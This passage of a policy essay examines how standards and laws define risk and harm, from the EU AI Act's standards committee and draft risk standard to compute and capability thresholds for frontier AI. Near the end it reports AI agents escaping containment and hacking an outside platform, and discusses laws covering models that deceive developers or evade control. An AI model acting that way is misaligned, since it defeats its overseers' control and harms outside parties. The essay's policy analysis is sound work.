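| Legal endogeneity | Judges accept industry practice without asking whether it works | Judges hear about the practice and let juries reject it |
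| Workable scope | A committee accepts broader wording once someone finds a way to test it | A committee rejects broader wording that is just as easy to test |

The evidence from the vehicle standards is mixed. Industry experts helped write ISO 21448, yet in 2022 the committee classed a car's failure to deal with indirect misuse as a shortcoming of the car, which firms' influence does not easily explain. The need for workable tests does not easily explain why ISO 26262 leaves out property damage either, because an engineer who can test whether a brake fault makes a car hit a cyclist can also test whether it makes the car hit a parked van. Still, grading injuries and property damage on one scale would be awkward, so convenience may have played a part.

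Edelman's theory fits the employment cases better than most of the product cases. Judge Bloom let the Key Largo jury hear SAE's account of the driver's role and decide how much weight to give it. The closest match is *Tesla v. Banner*, where meeting industry standards helped Tesla avoid punitive damages.

All three explanations can be true of the same definition. Engineers need to draw a limit somewhere, companies can influence where it falls, and companies have more reason to try if courts will later adopt the result. To separate these causes, a researcher would need the committee's drafts, comments and minutes, and a record of who employed each expert. In Europe, a campaign group has been trying to get much of this information from the committee that writes standards for AI.

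### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC set up a committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. It writes harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act, which is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. In *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) contrasted the Act, then still a proposal, with an EU law on boats that sets noise limits in decibels. The proposal instead required an "appropriate level of accuracy". Galvagna doubted that standards bodies had the expertise or legitimacy to decide what such wording means in practice when people's rights are at stake.

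JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members. The most detailed public count is in *Bias baked in* (2025) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. *Bias baked in* identified 143 people, mostly through LinkedIn. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 worked for universities and think tanks, and 13 for civil society organisations.

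The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry still supplied most participants and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. By February 2026, the Commission was instead citing a survey of JTC 21's members in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

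Both counts could be accurate if they treat consultants differently. Companies alone account for 38% of the 143 people in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample. If the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, 62% of the sample would have counted as non-industry. The survey results are on an internal platform, so the public cannot check how consultants answered.

The LinkedIn sample missed over a quarter of the registered experts, based on the Commission's figure of more than 200. It may also overrepresent consultants, who probably have more to gain than civil servants from advertising their membership online, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports it.

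Headcounts are a poor guide to influence. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. A company can join the national standards body in every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who appeared to have reached a consensus because they made much the same point, but who all had the same line manager. A former employee of the European consumer organisation BEUC, speaking on the record, described similar behaviour.

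EU law guarantees a place in standards work to four organisations representing consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses, though they have no vote. The EU gives them a total of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, including AI. They still have some influence, since the small-business organisation runs the working group responsible for the risk management standard. But small AI companies may want very different definitions from the people their software rejects for jobs.

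Companies can also set the terms before JTC 21 begins work. More than a third of the standards it was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of the ISO/IEC standards, and six of those editors represented companies. This supports Büthe and Mattli's point about getting involved early.

An early start did not guarantee success, however. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission judged it unsuitable for the AI Act, partly because of the standard's concept of risk. This does not prove that a more diverse committee produces different definitions, because JTC 21 also had to satisfy a law, with the Commission watching. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers, and in February 2025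 the Commission reviewed every draft.

Hennessy and Mügge argue in *European standardization in flux* that the EU has strong means of steering private standard-setters, from legal conditions to informal persuasion, but warn that using them could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation. An account that looks only at companies will therefore miss the Commission, which is a powerful participant even though its officials do not vote or draft the text.

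### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It modelled these demands on the rules the Commission applies to its own expert groups. Anjinho opened an inquiry in September, noting that the committee would have to make broad discretionary choices as well as technical ones.

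The European Commission replied that it had no record of the experts' employers, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each person. It argued that the 2024 judgment on toy standards did not apply to drafts, which have no legal effect until the Official Journal cites the finished standard. It also said releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Finally, members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and a rule like that would exclude every company that makes AI systems.

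That last argument is a good reason to allow conflicts of interest, but not to hide them. JTC 21 could keep its industry experts and publish who employs them. Publishing minutes is harder to justify, because an engineer may be less willing to concede a point if an employer or client will read about it. A list of employers would not have that effect, and it would let outsiders check the Commission's claim that most experts come from outside industry. That claim is difficult to assess when the Commission itself does not know where they work.

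In an April 2026 letter, European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the EU's top court had ruled on finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho closed the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more openness and made several suggestions, announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission is not legally obliged to follow them.

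### Finishing the drafts faster

While the inquiry was under way, CEN and CENELEC changed how JTC 21 worked. The standards were due in August 2025, but Euronews (2025) had reported that April that they would slip into 2026. In mid-October the two organisations' technical boards adopted a package of measures intended to make the standards available by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls the package exceptional.

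A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive the drafts "for information and final comments". Each draft would then go to a public enquiry, in which national bodies vote and anyone can comment. If the national bodies approved it, the standard could be published without the usual final vote, and the comments would be held until the next version.

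A definition can be published unchanged if the national bodies have voted yes, even if a consumer group pointed out during the enquiry that it doesn't account for children. Once the Official Journal cites the standard, companies that follow it keep their presumption of conformity while the committee works on the omission.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, called the decision unprecedented and reported that critics thought it broke the organisations' own rules. *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (MLex, 2025) reports that leaders of several of the committee's projects wrote to ask for the consensus process back. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, notes that the drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, which are among the subjects on which consensus had been hardest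 to reach.

CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as temporary and said the enquiry remained open to everyone. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a bulletin from the European Trade Union Confederation, reports that the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of the experts' concerns. According to ETUC, the Commission backed the measures at a meeting in November and blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The workload was heavy, as the risk management draft alone had drawn more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text.

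It was a mistake to let comments on definitions wait, because so many requirements depend on those definitions. Delay also causes problems, since without a standard each company has to interpret the law for itself, but CEN and CENELEC could have let the small group write the drafts and still required it to answer those comments before publication. Choosing people who were already active also favoured organisations that could afford to pay someone to take part, whatever the boards intended.

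### Five regularities, and cases against them

Some patterns recur in how courts and regulators treat a definition after a committee or legislature has written it. The evidence comes mostly from prominent American and European disputes, not a systematic sample. It leaves out definitions that worked without dispute and people who were injured but never sued, so the patterns are best treated as hypotheses.

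Dangers that a definition excludes often lead to a lawsuit or an investigation anyway. General Motors left collisions out of a car's intended use and then faced the *Larsen* suit. Cruise's pullover manoeuvre was arguably not a hazard under ISO 26262, but the company lost its driverless permits over it. Legal challenges don't always succeed, though. The Dutch anti-smoking foundation took its dispute over the ISO cigarette test to the EU's top court, and the ruling did not give it a different test.

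A jury does not have to blame the person to whom a standard gives a role. The Key Largo jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla despite the driver's role under SAE's Level 2. In Justine Hsu's case, however, the Los Angeles jury found for the company. A company can still benefit from how the standard assigns roles, but it has to persuade jurors who may care more about what its own records show.

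Words such as "acceptable" and "unreasonable" tend to postpone the decision about what is safe enough until people have been hurt. NHTSA, for example, had hundreds of Autopilot crashes to examine by the time Tesla issued its recall. Companies have freedom at first and uncertainty later, while the harm falls on the people injured in the meantime. An official number can prevent this delay, as the 90-decibel limit did in the knitting factory case, although the certainty it provided worked against Mrs Baker.

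Ambiguity seems to protect companies from regulators more than from private claimants. Chrysler avoided a recall because NHTSA had never specified where to put a metal block, whereas Irish Asphalt could not use an unclear sulphur requirement to escape its contract. But vague wording helped the California DMV when it suspended Cruise's permits. The difference may be that a company can plead lack of notice when a rule is unclear about what the company must do, while an agency has more discretion when a rule is unclear about when the agency may act.

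Legislation usually prevails when it conflicts with a standard. Medical device makers could no longer cite cost as a reason to stop reducing risks, even though their international standard allowed it, and the Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same pattern. But this can take years. Between the Commission's objection to the medical standard and the edition that listed the conflicts, a manufacturer could follow the more lenient text and still benefit from the presumption of conformity.

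## Risk and harm in the European AI standards

The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act partly because the two texts define risk differently. The Act, like Guide 51, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to managing AI risk, follow ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the objectives of the organisation applying the standard. The effect can be good or bad, so a chance of higher profits also counts as a risk.

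### One hiring tool under both definitions

Suppose a large employer builds a tool that screens 100,000 job applications a year. The tool learned from the company's past hires to mark down applicants with career breaks, so every year it rejects 2,000 women who would otherwise have got an interview. It saves the company €3 million in recruiters' time. The company's lawyers estimate a 5% chance each year of a discrimination case that would cost €4 million, and its IT department estimates a 30% chance of a week-long outage that would cost €1 million.

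| Event | Expected yearly cost to the employer | Effect on applicants | Rank by the employer's objectives | Rank by harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | €300,000 | Replies come a week late | First | Second |
| Discrimination | €200,000 | 2,000 women lose an interview | Second | First |

An employer interested only in money would not correct the tool if doing so cost €500,000 a year. Under the Act's definition, the harm occurs 2,000 times a year, and neither the €3 million saving nor the small chance of a lawsuit reduces it.

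ISO 31000 allows companies to set objectives other than profit. If an employer made fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, the 2,000 rejections would be a serious risk. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society. But each company chooses its objectives and how much each one matters, so ISO 31000's definition of risk protects applicants only as far as the company chooses.

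### Why the Commission wanted a European standard

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, raised the same objection in 2024. According to its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. International standards also tend to examine the organisation rather than the product, even though a company with well-run procedures can still sell a tool that discriminates.

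The Joint Research Centre added that a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. That rules out ISO/IEC 23894, however it defines risk. The Centre suggested product safety standards as a better model, although their drafters had never had to deal with fundamental rights.

The European Commission prefers to rely on international standards where they fit the law. It could perhaps have kept ISO/IEC 42001 and listed the conflicts in an annex, as CEN did for medical devices, but an annex works better for a few conflicting clauses than for a conflict over a word as basic as *risk*.

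CEN and CENELEC have been considering ISO/IEC 42001 for adoption as a European standard, though ETUC notes that they do not intend it to be harmonised under the AI Act. A company could therefore be certified to a European AI standard without gaining a presumption of conformity with the Act, and its customers might not realise this.

### What the draft standard counts as harm

JTC 21 began work on its own risk management standard in April 2024, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management*. iTeh Standards' catalogue page, *AI Risk Management*, reproduces much of the May 2026 text of the resulting draft, prEN 18228. The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout an AI system's life, and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

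The committee took its definitions of *hazard* and *risk* from Guide 51 but changed the definition of *harm*. It added interference with fundamental rights and removed damage to property and the environment. Such damage now counts only if it can lead to injury or to interference with fundamental rights.

The draft defines *interference* broadly, as an impairment of the protection that a right provides. The person affected need not suffer any loss or even know about the interference. A woman whom the hiring tool marked down has therefore been harmed even if she never learns why she was rejected and would not have got the job anyway.

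The draft handles property less well. It copies the Act's definition of a *serious incident*, which includes "serious harm to property or the environment", but then refers readers to its own definition of harm, which excludes most such damage. Property is also a fundamental right in the EU, so a provider (the Act's term for whoever develops an AI system or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name) could not be sure whether a robot that wrecks a greenhouse has caused harm. The committee could fix this by using "damage" in the definition of a serious incident.

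The draft's definition of acceptable risk follows Guide 51. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose 50,000 men and 50,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and a hiring tool passes 5,000 of the men. If the employer decided that women's pass rate need only be 80% of men's, the tool could pass only 4,000 women and still meet the criterion.

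That criterion would not protect the employer from discrimination law, but it could make the risk look acceptable in the company's own file. The draft partly addresses this with an annex on setting criteria for interference with rights and a note recommending consultation when providers define their criteria. But the annex is only informative, so a provider can conform to the standard without following it.

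### Putting a right into a formula

The Act's definition of risk comes from a technical tradition concerned with things like burns and broken bones. Applying it to dignity, free expression or a fair trial is harder. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, discuss the objection, which several legal scholars have raised, that measuring the value of a right is a contradiction. The argument has three main steps:

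1. Combining probability with severity requires some measure of severity.
2. Rights have no common unit. Money may suit a loss of property, but not a loss of free speech.
3. Rights limit what companies and governments may do, so a low probability or a large benefit to others does not excuse a violation.

The Commission accepted part of the second step in its 2021 impact assessment for the Act, where it concluded that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in monetary terms.

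Courts do already put monetary values on violations of rights. An EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. Courts also judge how serious an interference is when they decide whether it was proportionate. But damages compensate someone for a breach that has already happened, and do not entitle a company to plan on committing breaches and paying €400 for each.

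Gasiola and colleagues rely more on a second reply, that analysts can rank interferences without assigning them numerical values. Court decisions gradually reveal such a ranking, since each decision that puts one right ahead of another adds to it. But ranks cannot meaningfully be multiplied by probabilities. Suppose severity is ranked from 1 to 4. A leak of applicants' health data has a severity of 4 and a probability of 1%, while a late rejection email has a severity of 1 and a probability of 10%. The leak then scores 0.04 and the email 0.1, so the email looks worse. If the four ranks are instead numbered 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the leak scores 10 and the email still scores 0.1, so the leak looks a hundred times worse.

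A *severity-first* method avoids the multiplication. The analyst sorts possible harms by severity, sets a threshold, and estimates probability only for those above it. This excludes the late email immediately but keeps the leak, which a probability-first method could discard because it is rare.

Gasiola and colleagues find the severity-first approach in the Act itself. With some exceptions, the Act bans the police from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, however likely harm is in each case. It also classifies certain uses, including hiring, as high-risk, and only then lets some providers show that their particular system poses no significant risk.

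This answers the third step for the practices the Act bans outright, but not for the many interferences the law permits for a good enough reason. For those, Gasiola and colleagues would weigh the harm against the system's purpose, and then the remaining risk against the burden of regulation. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. This weighing brings the owner's interests back in, since running a business is also a fundamental right in the EU. The employer's €3 million saving would carry some weight, though it could not justify interfering with the core of a right.

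The critics are right about harm that a company already knows about. Once the employer has found that its tool rejects 2,000 women a year because of career breaks, it no longer has a probability to estimate and has to ask whether discrimination law allows this. A formula is more useful before the harm is known. An employer with forty possible problems and time to test only ten can sensibly rank them by severity and then by probability.

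The probability of harm depends on whether it is measured for each application or across all of them. Suppose a tool discriminates against one applicant in 10,000. The chance of harm is 0.01% for each application, but over 100,000 applications the chance of harming at least one person is more than 99.99%. Both figures are correct, and a provider that wants a low risk rating has a reason to report the first.

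Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of choice "risk hacking". They warn that providers may also collect less data, because a harm that nobody has observed can be recorded as having a probability of zero. If the employer checks 300 decisions and finds no discrimination, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean discrimination against 1,000 applicants a year. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations. A standard could do this with little extra work by requiring providers to report the yearly number of people harmed and the upper end of the plausible range.

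The Act itself gives providers little help in finding particular dangers. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits the Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements, which four AI specialists classified. Only a minority directly address something that makes AI risky, such as incomplete training data. Most require a process or a document, and one requires only that the instructions include the provider's contact details.

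The number of requirements is a poor measure of their importance, since running a risk management system could uncover more dangers than following a dozen narrower rules. But what the system uncovers depends heavily on what the company means by risk. An employer that assessed the risks of its hiring tool against its own objectives could set up the process and complete the documents while ranking an outage above discrimination.

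### Later deadlines and the first cited standard

The high-risk rules were due to apply to hiring tools and other stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal nine days before that date and postponed them. The dates are now:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
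| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Missing standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the standards and guidelines before the rules applied. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Commission had first proposed to link the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support, with the new dates as the latest possible start. The final law fixes the dates instead, which is better for applicants because a committee that includes the regulated companies can no longer affect when the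 rules begin.

One AI standard, EN 18286 on quality management for AI providers, now gives a presumption of conformity under the Act. It failed its first public enquiry in January 2026, when too few countries supported it and it drew 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC published a revised version by the end of July, as announced in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal with effect from 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated that month, lists the other requested standards as still in development.

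EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, such as who is responsible for what and how it keeps records. An employer that follows it has no presumption that its hiring tool's risks are acceptable, because prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management, covers that. The draft went out for enquiry in May 2026. Finland took comments until 9 July and Germany, whose edition included a German translation, until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

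The planned publication date for the risk management standard is 30 March 2027. The Commission cited EN 18286 at least 11 weeks after its publication. At that pace, it would cite the risk management standard in mid-June 2027, and providers of hiring tools would have less than six months to apply it. A failed vote like the one on EN 18286 could take up most of that time.

### Parallels with the medical device dispute

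Part of the dispute over ISO 14971, the medical device standard, is already recurring because prEN 18228, the draft AI standard, also leaves companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. The draft takes its definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971 and its definition of severity from a guide for people who write medical device standards. JTC 21 had a reason to leave the level of acceptable risk open, since no single level could suit both a hiring tool and a system that controls a power station. But it could have set limits for particular uses or left them to later standards.

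Legislation has again overridden an international standard, but this time the Commission acted before any company could rely on the standard for a presumption of conformity. This delayed the rules for hiring tools by 16 months, during which rejected applicants have to rely on older laws, such as those against discrimination.

Unlike medical device makers, who kept a single worldwide standard, AI providers have an international management standard and a separate European one. Large companies can probably comply with both, but a small one may have to choose between the certificate its foreign customers want and the presumption of conformity it needs in Europe.

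No comparable public dispute over cost has broken out yet, but the Act's wording could lead to one. The Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible". Like "as far as possible" in the medical device directives, that phrase contains no reference to cost. The employer in the example has the technology to make the €500,000 correction and could afford it. If the Commission reads the phrase as strictly as it did the one for medical devices, the employer could not refuse to make the correction on the grounds that it costs more than the lawsuits it would prevent.

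Providers may argue instead from the *state of the art*, which the draft directs them to consider and defines as generally accepted good practice rather than the latest research. If most hiring tools on the market penalise career breaks, a provider could claim that its own tool meets the state of the art even though it does the same. Like Toyota's evidence about rival pickups, this comparison could help show what is feasible, but not that the result is acceptable to the people the tool rejects.

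## Capability and catastrophic harm in rules for frontier AI

Legislators have written separate rules for *frontier AI*, the most advanced general-purpose models, because they fear a single event that kills dozens of people or does a billion dollars in damage, whereas a hiring tool harms applicants one at a time. They have no accident statistics for such events, so the rules rely instead on how much computing went into a model and what the model can do.

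### One model, five test results

A *capability* is something a model can do, such as finding an unknown flaw in a program. A dangerous capability is a hazard in Guide 51's sense. The risk also depends on who has access to the model, what safeguards are in place and how well potential targets can defend themselves.

Capabilities are hard to measure because the result depends on how the test is run. Open Philanthropy, a research funder, has argued that capability evaluations are "not on track for the role they are expected to play" in policy. It counts the test conditions as part of an evaluation, along with the tasks and the grading. One of those conditions is *elicitation*, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance with prompts, tools and supporting software. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) forecast that, by the start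 of 2026, scores on a benchmark of real software bugs would reach 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. A company with a threshold of 70% could have been above or below it, depending on the level of elicitation.

Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards once its model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. For simplicity, every task is equally hard, and a task counts as completed if any attempt succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt then has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of completing a task within five attempts.

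| Test | Chance per attempt | Attempts | Tasks completed | Threshold of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public version, which refuses most hacking requests | 2% | 5 | 10% | Not reached |
| Refusals removed | 20% | 1 | 20% | Not reached |
| Refusals removed | 20% | 5 | 67% | Reached |
| Refusals removed, hacking tools added | 35% | 1 | 35% | Not reached |
| Refusals removed, hacking tools added | 35% | 2 | 58% | Reached |

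The right test depends on the attacker. A hacker finds out at once whether a break-in has worked and can try again for a few cents, so five attempts are too few. Someone trying to grow a pathogen may have no way of telling which of five sets of instructions is correct, so a single attempt is more realistic. Testing the public version makes sense only if the company is confident that nobody will get round the refusals or steal the model. If the threshold does not specify these conditions, the company can choose them after seeing the results.

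Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on what it is compared with. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes *threat simulations*, in which novices work through the main steps of an attack with and without the model, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Suppose 4% succeed with a search engine, 8% with last year's chatbot and 10% with the new model. The new model raises success by 150% over the search engine but by only 25% over the old chatbot. If every company could use the previous chatbot as its baseline, a series of small increases could add up to a large danger without any company crossing a threshold.

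### Definitions in American and European law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, partly closes that loophole. It exempts information only if the public can already get it in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose model. The main definitions in California, New York and the EU are as follows.

| Rule | Term | Meaning | Compute threshold | Training that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
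| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | More than 10^26 operations | The original run, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Catastrophic risk | As in California | More than 10^26 operations | As in California |
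| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Everything meant to improve the model before deployment, including making synthetic data |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | A risk specific to high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale; no number of deaths | As above | As above |
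| EU code of practice (2025) | Systemic risk | As in the Act; providers must always assess weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | As in the Act | As in the Act |

The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), adds that the harm must come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and follow it.

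New York's law initially differed more from California's. The version signed in December 2025 used the term "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026 the governor signed a rewritten version that closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups SB 315 with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, but Illinois also requires yearly independent audits from 2028.

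An earlier draft of California's bill, which a California Assembly committee analysed in 2025, set the threshold at more than 100 people. The final law uses 50, but its opening findings don't explain why. Still, an arbitrary number is easier to apply than "unreasonable risk", and companies know it in advance.

The words "single incident" may exclude more harm than the $1 billion threshold does. Suppose a model helps 1,000 unconnected fraudsters steal $2 million each. The victims lose $2 billion, but each theft is far below the threshold. The statute's wording mistakenly leaves out the combined loss. Companies can make the same mistake when they assess vehicle hazards one at a time under ISO 26262.

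The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparing a model with the most advanced models, so a model can lose its high-impact status by falling behind the frontier without becoming any less dangerous. Because systemic risk must be "specific to" those capabilities, a model behind the frontier cannot pose a systemic risk under the Act, whatever it helps people do. A relative definition keeps up with technical progress, unlike a fixed threshold, but lawmakers should have added an absolute test as well.

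SB 53 also requires companies to report *critical safety incidents* within 15 days. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about counts without that condition, and so does a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), California's government said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. A definition meant to give early warning of catastrophes thus excluded an event that many people would regard as such a warning. In November, the Governor of California proposed wider incident reporting in *Governor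 Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), citing dozens of cases in which models had escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms.

### A model below 10^26 operations

California and New York set the threshold in their frontier AI rules at 10^26 training operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous post, reports that Anthropic confirmed the figure includes later training stages, which California also counts. A commenter on the post guesses that Anthropic's largest models, such as Fable and Mythos, exceeded the threshold.

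A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations in a training run as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model is trained on. A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, would therefore take about 4.8 × 10^25 operations.

| Stage | Operations | California | EU |
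|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 4.8 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | 0.2 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Writing part of the training text with another model | 2.5 × 10^25 | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Total | | 8.0 × 10^25 | 10.5 × 10^25 |

In the EU, this model is more than ten times over the threshold. Its provider must notify the European Commission and has the duties that come with systemic risk, unless it can show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. In California, the model is not a frontier model unless a court decides that generating synthetic text is part of the "original training run", which would put the total just above the state's threshold.

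If the court decides that the smaller model isn't a frontier model, a developer that has also trained a bigger one is still a "frontier developer", but most of its duties concern its frontier models. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report when it releases the smaller model. SB 53 encourages the developer to report any critical safety incident that model causes, but does not require it to. New York uses the same definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so it has the same gap. Ordinary liability law still applies in both states, because no compute threshold limits a negligence claim.

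### For and against counting operations

The best reason to define the frontier by compute is that a company can know before it starts training whether the law will apply. The company also can't lower its compute figure by holding back effort, as it can with its score on a capability test. A high threshold spares universities and small firms, which cannot afford such a training run. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, using criteria that reflect these advantages. The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

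Outsiders have not done well so far at verifying how much compute a model used. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. People who believed those estimates would have thought California's law covered models that it did not.

The more serious objection is that compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If these cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would take about 7 × 10^25 in 2026 and 2 × 10^25 in 2027. New models with that capability would fall below the compute threshold in American law within a year, just as more companies became able to afford to train them.

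Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 against o3's 149, even though its lower loss should have made it the better model. A limit on loss could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model.

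Legislators could base the threshold on spending instead. A Michigan bill covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. But better algorithms reduce both the money and the operations needed to reach a given capability, so a spending threshold would go out of date in the same way. A proposed California ballot measure that the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) analysed in January would have a new state commission define a capability threshold. Such a threshold addresses the danger directly, but the commission would have to settle all the questions about attempts, tools and refusals.

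A combination of measures would work better than any one alone. Compute should remain the test of whether a *company* is covered, since it is simple and can be applied early. A covered company's duties should extend to every model it releases that does as well as its own frontier models on the same dangerous-capability tests, however little compute was used to train it. This would cover capable smaller models from the leading companies without affecting universities. It would miss a company that reached the frontier without crossing the compute threshold, so the state would also need a power like the European Commission's to designate individual models.

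California cannot make this change quickly. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General revise the definitions by regulation, but in the final version the Department of Technology only makes recommendations to the legislature, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department has to keep the definition simple and make sure it covers models at the frontier, and after Kaplan's disclosure it will struggle to do both with a single number.

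### The thresholds companies write for themselves

SB 53 requires each large developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, but sets no capability threshold itself. The companies' wording therefore has legal consequences. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their risk practices and disclose the evidence while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. The three best-known frameworks use similar ideas but different tests.

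| Framework | Biological or chemical weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons | Fully automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large, top-tier research teams |
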